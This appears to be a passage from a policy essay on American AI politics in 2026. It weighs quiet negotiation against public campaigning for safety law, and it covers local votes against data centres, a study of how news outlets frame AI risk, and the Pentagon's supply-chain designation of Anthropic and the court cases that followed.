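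The ban on construction would also stay in place until every condition was met. Even if Congress passed an excellent law on testing models, the ban would remain if legislators had not yet agreed about union labour. The sponsors could reply that this is deliberate, since companies desperate to build would have to bargain over everything at once. That makes more sense as a negotiating position than as a law, and Leicht says that even would-be supporters defend the bill only for the message it sends. The Associated Press reporter Matthew Daly thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber (Daly, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*).

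The bill supports Leicht's claim about precision, but not every safety rule needs that much. A law requiring developers to keep records of their tests for five years would do some good even if seven would have been better. Even rough versions of whistleblower protections and incident-reporting requirements bring information to light. Precision matters more for rules that decide which models the government can block, or how much computing power brings a company under the law. A mistake in those rules could miss dangerous models or stop harmless ones.

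### Whether a quiet settlement would be better

One objection to Leicht's fourth step is that organised business does best when the public isn't paying attention. Anthropic's confidential draft bill, for example, was weaker than its later public proposals.

Leicht replies that supporters of regulation have money, experts and allies in Washington, unlike poor charities fighting the tobacco industry. Campaign spending supports this. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million on the midterms, against $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation. However, Anthropic is a major backer of the groups that want stricter rules, and a developer's money does not show that people independent of the industry could match it in a private negotiation. Mamdani's former campaign manager expects neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to help when it matters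 most, because any rule that greatly reduced the danger would also reduce their profits.

Leicht also thinks companies have a good reason to compromise now, since they will face harsher rules later if the public gets angry. But that prospect will persuade them only if they believe the public might get angry. If every campaigner took Leicht's advice and kept quiet, companies would have less to fear and less reason to compromise.

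Much of the disagreement depends on how likely a quiet deal is. Suppose a modest rule agreed in private would provide 2 units of public benefit and has a 40% chance of passing, so that route is worth 0.8 on average. Suppose a public campaign has a 20% chance of winning a strong, well-designed law worth 10, a 30% chance of producing a harmful one worth −4, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its average value is also 0.8 (2 − 1.2). Campaigning becomes the better choice if the chance of a private deal falls to 20%, while the private route becomes better if the chance of a harmful law rises to 40% instead. Nobody knows the real numbers, but two people who agree about everything else could reach opposite conclusions because one trusts the companies more.

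People who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe soon have another reason to campaign. Leicht describes raising salience as a way to increase volatility, and a gamble is more attractive to people who expect disaster otherwise.

Waiting also carries a risk. Leicht wants to give elected officials until at least the next presidential election, in 2028, to work on AI without much public pressure. They could still regulate the industry before then, so this is compatible with Trahan's view that Congress must act before 2028. But if the private talks fail, the country could lose two years and still have no law. The government would then be unprepared for an emergency, and Leicht attributes the overreaction to hacking in 2026 to the same lack of preparation.

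Leicht admits to being troubled by the democratic objection that the public has a right to decide how to govern a technology that will affect everyone. Leicht answers that elected representatives may reasonably try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result. Most laws come about this way. But voters can only judge what they can see, and the White House kept its framework for reviewing models secret even after finishing it. A private negotiation would have a stronger claim to legitimacy if Congress published the text and held hearings before voting.

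### What voters restricted in November 2026

If attention tends to follow existing grievances, local votes on data centres should show which ones. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures and that 77% of voters opposed the developments.

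Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures and Illinois had seven. Four Ohio communities, including Conneaut and Defiance, banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned data centres altogether (Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Janesville, Wisconsin, any project costing more than $450 million on a former industrial site now needs voter approval. Ballotpedia's summary of this rule in *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) does not mention AI. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial developments.

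Voters worried about data centres' electricity and water use, noise and land use, according to Trapnell. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control, and Mahoney describes anger about pollution, which Black communities in particular have been fighting for years. In one of the earliest disputes, Memphis residents challenged pollution from a data centre owned by Musk's xAI. Their complaint was against a frontier developer, but it concerned air pollution rather than what the company's models might do.

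Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) sorts ballot questions about data centres into bans, limits on power use, zoning, agreements with developers, requirements for voter approval, and advisory votes. None of these categories concerns model safety. But Redbud counted only measures about data centres, and a town has no obvious power to regulate how OpenAI tests a model, so the votes can't show that people don't care about model safety.

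These measures were not especially imprecise either, since residents who opposed large data centres voted to ban them. Leicht's objection applies better to using the same anger to pass a national bill to control dangerous models.

The local votes could still affect frontier AI a good deal. Hashim reports that the day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If that happened, people worried about their electricity bills could slow frontier AI more than any American safety law has. But they would slow careful and careless developers alike, and some companies would build abroad instead, where Leicht suggested Australia as a location.

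### Which AI risks the news covers

News coverage also influences where attention goes. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles from outlets in six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the harms each article described and sort them into seven categories. On samples the researchers had labelled themselves, the model's labels closely matched theirs.

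Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles, 37.3% of American ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Coverage of malicious uses, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, ranged from 31.1% of articles in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. Failures of AI systems, which include dangerous abilities and loss of control, were most common in Israel and the United States, but appeared in only about a fifth of articles there. A legislator who judged the risks by the news would therefore get a different impression in each country, but system failures would not rank first in any of them.

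Within the United States, the researchers compared outlets by political leaning.

| Type of risk | Share of articles in left-wing outlets | Share of articles in right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Similar percentages can reflect very different concerns. On malicious use, right-wing outlets warned that the government might use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-wing outlets warned that AI could spread far-right propaganda. Both audiences might tell a pollster that they wanted AI regulated for bias, but they would want nearly opposite rules.

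Coverage of system failures contained no such partisan language. Left-wing outlets wrote more about unreliable models with weak safeguards, and right-wing outlets wrote more about mass harm or extinction, but these concerns are compatible. This is encouraging for people who want a law both parties can support. However, fewer than 500 articles came from right-wing outlets, and the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because many were behind paywalls.

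The sample also ended well before the summer of 2026. After an Anthropic researcher's resignation drew attention to extinction risk that September, social-media accounts accused people who warn about AI of promoting left-wing or globalist agendas. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups amplified these accusations. Tyler Johnston has a side in the dispute, since he runs the Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies' conduct. Despite these accusations, the FRONTIER Act still has sponsors from both parties, and *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes opposition to AI shared by the populist left and right.

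Some critics of AI companies worry instead that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, and others read about present harms or AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

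The experiments measured what individuals worried about soon after reading, when nothing forced them to choose. Newspaper front pages and legislative timetables have limited space, so one subject could still displace another there. People also do not necessarily act on what worries them. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British research group, asked 3,467 British adults how willing they were to act after reading about various harms from AI. On the group's index, environmental harm scored 100 and extinction 14. That fits the American ballots, in which people who may well have had several fears about AI voted on the one that concerned their own neighbourhood.

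### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Political pressure can also fall on a single company. Leicht's essay describes Pentagon head Pete Hegseth as a culture warrior who turned his dispute with Anthropic into a crusade. The dispute began over a contract. The dates below come from the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

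Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to put a clause allowing any lawful use into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and Anthropic received the notice the next day. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

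By then the quarrel was very public. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company "radical left". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Attention also helped Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend.

Hegseth had made parallel designations under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed the kind of security risk the law covers, partly because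 Anthropic could still influence how its models behaved.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree. The September ruling stands until it does.

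The two rulings do not necessarily conflict. The Washington majority asked whether the department had good grounds to see a security risk, while the California court asked whether officials were punishing the company for what it had said. An official can have both a sound reason and a vindictive one for the same decision. In such cases, American courts usually ask whether the government would have made the same decision if the company had kept quiet.

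### Telling accountability from retaliation

The Pentagon can say it is defending accountability, because voters elect the president who appoints the defence secretary, while nobody elected Amodei to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary for a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) makes the practical argument that the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with essential operations.

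That is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude, but the supply-risk designation also bars its contractors from using Claude in the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic argues that if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the government can punish companies for refusing its demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

Four questions help separate the two: did officials apply a general rule, did they state their reasons, can someone independent review the decision, and do rivals get the same treatment? California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is a useful comparison because it also concerns one famous developer.

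| Question | Pentagon and Anthropic | California and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a general rule? | The contract clause was general, but the designation named one company | Yes, the law on unfair business practices covers every business |
| Did officials state their reasons? | Yes, but Anthropic says it had no proper chance to answer first | Yes, in a public complaint after an investigation |
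| Can someone independent review it? | Yes, but only after it took effect, and two courts disagreed | Yes, a judge must rule before the company pays a penalty |
| Do rivals get the same treatment? | Unclear, because OpenAI accepted different terms | Not so far, though other developers had similar incidents |

California does better on the first three questions, but not clearly on the fourth.

OpenAI agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, but Sam Altman said the contract also reflected the company's own limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If those limits restrict the military as much as Anthropic's would have, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for conditions it accepted from OpenAI. If they only restate existing law, the two companies wanted different terms and the Pentagon had a reason to treat them differently. Outsiders would need to see the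 full contracts to be sure which is true.

Officials could formally pass each of these tests and still be retaliating. They can write a general rule that happens to affect only one company, or find a respectable reason for a decision they have already made. Independent review is the hardest test to fake, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and a company can lose its customers long before a court decides. So it matters a great deal whether officials must hear the company's case before they act.

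Anthropic's petition says the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. If that is right, an administration of either party could use that power. A future Democratic administration could use it against xAI, with support from voters who dislike Elon Musk.
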